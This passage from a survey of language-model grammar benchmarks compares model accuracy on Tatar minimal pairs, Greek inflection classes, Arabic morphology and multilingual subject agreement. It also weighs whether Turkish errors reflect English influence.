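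In *TatBLiMP*, Saetov and Gaynullin (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in Tatar, a relative of Turkish with about five million speakers. They adapted 15 areas from the Turkish test, added one, and used 1,248 pairs.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TATlit | 478 million | Tatar only | 97.5% |
| Goldfish | 125 million | Tatar only | 97.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Multilingual | 92.4% |
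| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | Multilingual | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | Multilingual, Tatar officially supported | 81.1% |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | Multilingual | 80.3% |

A model with 125 million parameters therefore beats one almost a thousand times its size. When Saetov and Gaynullin divided each sentence's log probability by its length in bytes, the gap grew, and gpt-oss fell to 67.7%. But that measure, like the length-adjusted scores used with CALQUE, can favour the longer sentence.

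### Greek endings come in classes

Turkish suffixes are regular, and a speaker can add them to almost any suitable root. In Greek, one ending combines several meanings, and its form also depends on the word's class. The stem may change as well, as in *parélava*, "I received", from *paralamváno*, "I receive". A noun's dictionary form doesn't always show its class. For example, *pelátis*, "customer", has the plural *pelátes*, while *manávis*, "greengrocer", has *manávides*. A model has to learn which pattern each word follows, and it has few chances to learn this for a rare word.

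*MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 Greek nouns, adjectives and verbs from 53 inflection classes. Most of the words were uncommon, to make models apply a rule instead of remembering a form. For each word, models had to either pick the correct form from four options or write it themselves. Half the items covered a whole set of forms, such as a verb's six persons in one tense, and a model had to get all of them right.

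| Model | Parameters (billions) | Picks the right form | Writes all forms correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 | 27 | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 81.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 64.0% | 52.6% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22 | 83.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 77.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama-Krikri-8B (Greek) | 8 | 81.6% | 30.2% |
| Meltemi-7B (Greek) | 7 | 76.8% | 13.6% |

EuroLLM-22B and Qwen3.6-27B recognise Greek forms about equally well, but Qwen3.6 writes them correctly far more often. High scores on recognition tests, such as minimal pairs, therefore don't show that a model can produce the forms. The two Greek-focused models, Meltemi and Krikri, may do badly partly because they are small. Meltemi also scored only 35.1% on an English instruction-following test, so some of its failures may come from ignoring the required answer format. Krikri scored 81.1%, so this explanation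 is less likely for it.

Perros and colleagues built the top model by further training Qwen3.6-27B. They kept the benchmark's words out of the training data that targeted inflection, yet the share of fully correct answers rose from 63% to 84%, so more suitable training could largely correct the base model's weakness in Greek. The training recipe is proprietary, and one linguist checked all the items, so an independent set of words would make the result more convincing. None of the models used step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped with long sets of forms.

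Models also struggle with rare forms in Arabic. Arabic fits a root's consonants into vowel patterns and then attaches affixes and pronouns, so *wa-yaktubūna-hā*, "and they write it", is one word. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) gave models a dictionary form and a list of grammatical features for each of more than 600,000 test items. Models had most trouble with rare and unseen forms and with words that had conjunctions or pronouns attached. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) found missing affixes and affixes in the wrong order in models' Arabic, the same kinds of error as in Turkish. A tokeniser's alignment with Arabic morphemes was neither necessary nor sufficient for building words well.

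### Agreement in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tests one part of grammar, agreement with the subject, much more widely. The team automatically generated 128,321 minimal pairs from annotated text. In each pair, a verb or participle agrees with its subject in number, person or gender in one sentence but not in the other. To avoid applying the English rule everywhere, they first checked how agreement works in each language. In the Turkish data, 84% of plural subjects that came before the verb had a singular verb, so they left out pairs that would have marked this as an error.

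The study covered 42 models. The table shows average accuracy for the largest models in three families and for the small monolingual Goldfish models. Rare languages are the 60% with the least text on the web. Goldfish covers only 70 of the 101 languages, so it has no figure in the rare-languages column. The last column compares all four on those 70.

| Model | English | Rare languages | Languages covered by Goldfish |
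|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0% | 81.1% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 85.1% |
| Goldfish 125M | 96.4% | – | 93.8% |

Llama 3 70B was significantly more accurate than Llama 3 8B in 48 languages and significantly less accurate in none, but no language gained more than 10 points. The amount of training text also matters. Large multilingual models did better in languages with more web text, while the Goldfish models, which were trained on similar amounts of text for most languages, did not. Tuning the models into chat assistants lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average.

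The Goldfish models were significantly better than all the others in 14 languages. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models learn a language's grammar less well when that language makes up a tiny part of the training mix, but they leave open whether this is because there is too little text or because many languages have to fit into one shared space. If the shared space is the cause, the problem would arise whether or not English dominated.

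*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark "fairly simple", since Goldfish models average 95.8% on its European languages. The benchmark also leans heavily towards Indo-European languages, partly because this kind of agreement is most common in them. Its averages are therefore better evidence about the effects of scale and data than about the difference between agglutinative and fusional languages.

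### Invented words and the size of a language

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, tried to separate the effects of data and grammar. They asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented words in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek, with 30 words per language. In one English item, a *sottle* appeared in the garden yesterday, and the task was to give the word for two of them. BERT, an older model, failed almost completely. The other models were about as accurate as people overall and more accurate in English. Four models got every Spanish plural right.

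To explain the differences between languages, the team compared the number of speakers, a proxy for the amount of training text, with a complexity score calculated from a grammar database. Both were significant predictors, but the number of speakers fitted the results better.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the title suggests, because it covers only four languages. The two predictors give English and Spanish the same ranks and differ only in whether they predict better results in Greek or in Catalan. Models did better in Greek, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.072$). Some Catalan errors were spelling mistakes, and in others a model answered *més*, "more", instead of giving a plural. Pantelidou and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of speakers is a rough proxy for the amount of text. Swahili has about 150 million speakers and Basque 800,000,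 yet Basque has six times as many Wikipedia articles.

None of the four languages is agglutinative, and the complexity score covers the whole grammar instead of noun plurals. The result fits the other studies' finding that data is important, but it can't explain the gap in overall scores between Turkish and Russian.

### Which errors follow an English pattern?

An error that follows an English pattern is better evidence of English influence if models trained without English make it less often. In TurBLiMP, Başar and colleagues tested Turkish-only and multilingual models on the same sentences, which allows this comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in four areas. The Goldfish model in the table was trained on a gigabyte of Turkish.

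| Area of Turkish grammar | Goldfish (Turkish only) | cosmosGPT (Turkish only) | Llama 3.1 8B | EuroLLM 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a repeated verb | 14.9 | 40.2 | 63.8 | 73.2 |
| Required *bir*, "a" | 94.3 | 94.2 | 80.1 | 93.3 |
| Singular subject, singular verb | 94.8 | 97.5 | 84.8 | 93.7 |
| Relative clauses | 82.0 | 93.0 | 80.3 | 83.9 |

The pairs with a missing verb are the hardest. The correct order is "the jacket Pelin and the trousers Cem chose". The wrong version puts the subject before the object in the second half ("Cem the trousers"), as in English. English influence isn't needed to explain this error, because subject before object is also the usual Turkish order, and both Turkish-only models in the table chose the wrong version more often than the multilingual ones. BERTurk, which is also Turkish-only but reads a sentence in both directions, scored 87.5%.

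English patterns should help with the indefinite article *bir* and with singular subjects, since English also requires the article and rejects a plural verb after a singular subject. Llama still does worse than the Turkish-only models, which fits limited exposure to Turkish better than interference from English. The multilingual models are also well behind cosmosGPT on relative clauses like "the student whom the proctor warned". The incorrect sentences give "proctor" the accusative ending instead of the genitive, which doesn't match an English pattern either, because English nouns take no ending in this position.

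The team also put the subject, object and verb in all six possible orders and tested whether models still gave a wrong case ending a lower probability than the correct one. If EuroLLM processed Turkish through English word order, this difference should be largest in the English order. In sentences with one object, its average margin in log probability was 5.24 in the usual Turkish order (subject, object, verb), 4.39 with the object first and the subject last, and 3.40 in the English order. This pattern more closely matches how often each order occurs in written Turkish.

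English verbs don't agree with their subjects in gender, so gender agreement is another check for English bias. In MultiBLiMP, Llama 3 70B scored 91.1% on subject–verb agreement in gender and 87.4% in number, and Gemma 3 27B shows the same difference. The two figures cover different sets of languages, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no particular weakness in a kind of agreement that English verbs lack.

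Saetov and Gaynullin tried to include English and Russian patterns in their ungrammatical sentences. In the area they added to the Turkish list, the wrong sentences have a plural noun after a numeral, where Tatar, like Turkish, uses the singular. But the weakest results they single out are in other areas. Qwen3-32B scored 51% on where a question word can stand in a sentence with a participle clause, and 70% each on irregular verb forms and subject agreement. Frequent errors with numerals would also be hard to attribute to English, since Russian uses a plural after "five" too, and Russian patterns are common in Tatar journalism.

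Native speakers' mistakes can help rule out English as the cause of a model's error. Models sometimes gave the invented Catalan word *famí* the plural *famís* instead of the correct *famins*. The error looks like English *-s*, but some Catalan speakers made it too. In Greek, both people and models gave *lígres* or *lígrides* as the plural of the invented word *lígris*, following the plural patterns of the Greek words for "customer" and "greengrocer".

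MORFES and the tests by Ismayilzada and colleagues can't make this separation, because they compare models with a correct answer or with people and include no monolingual model. Pairing each English-like wrong ending with an equally rare wrong ending that follows no English pattern would help, as CALQUE's Japanese control did for whole phrases. None of these studies has such a control for word endings.

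English has also influenced the choice of what to test. Saetov and Gaynullin point out that their list of areas comes from an English benchmark by way of the Turkish one, and that each wrong sentence must consist of real words. This rule excludes violations of vowel harmony, such as *kitaplär* for *kitaplar* ("books"), because they produce non-words. Such errors are among the first things a Tatar speaker would notice. Saetov and Gaynullin have begun a second benchmark to cover vowel harmony, suffix order and evidential endings.
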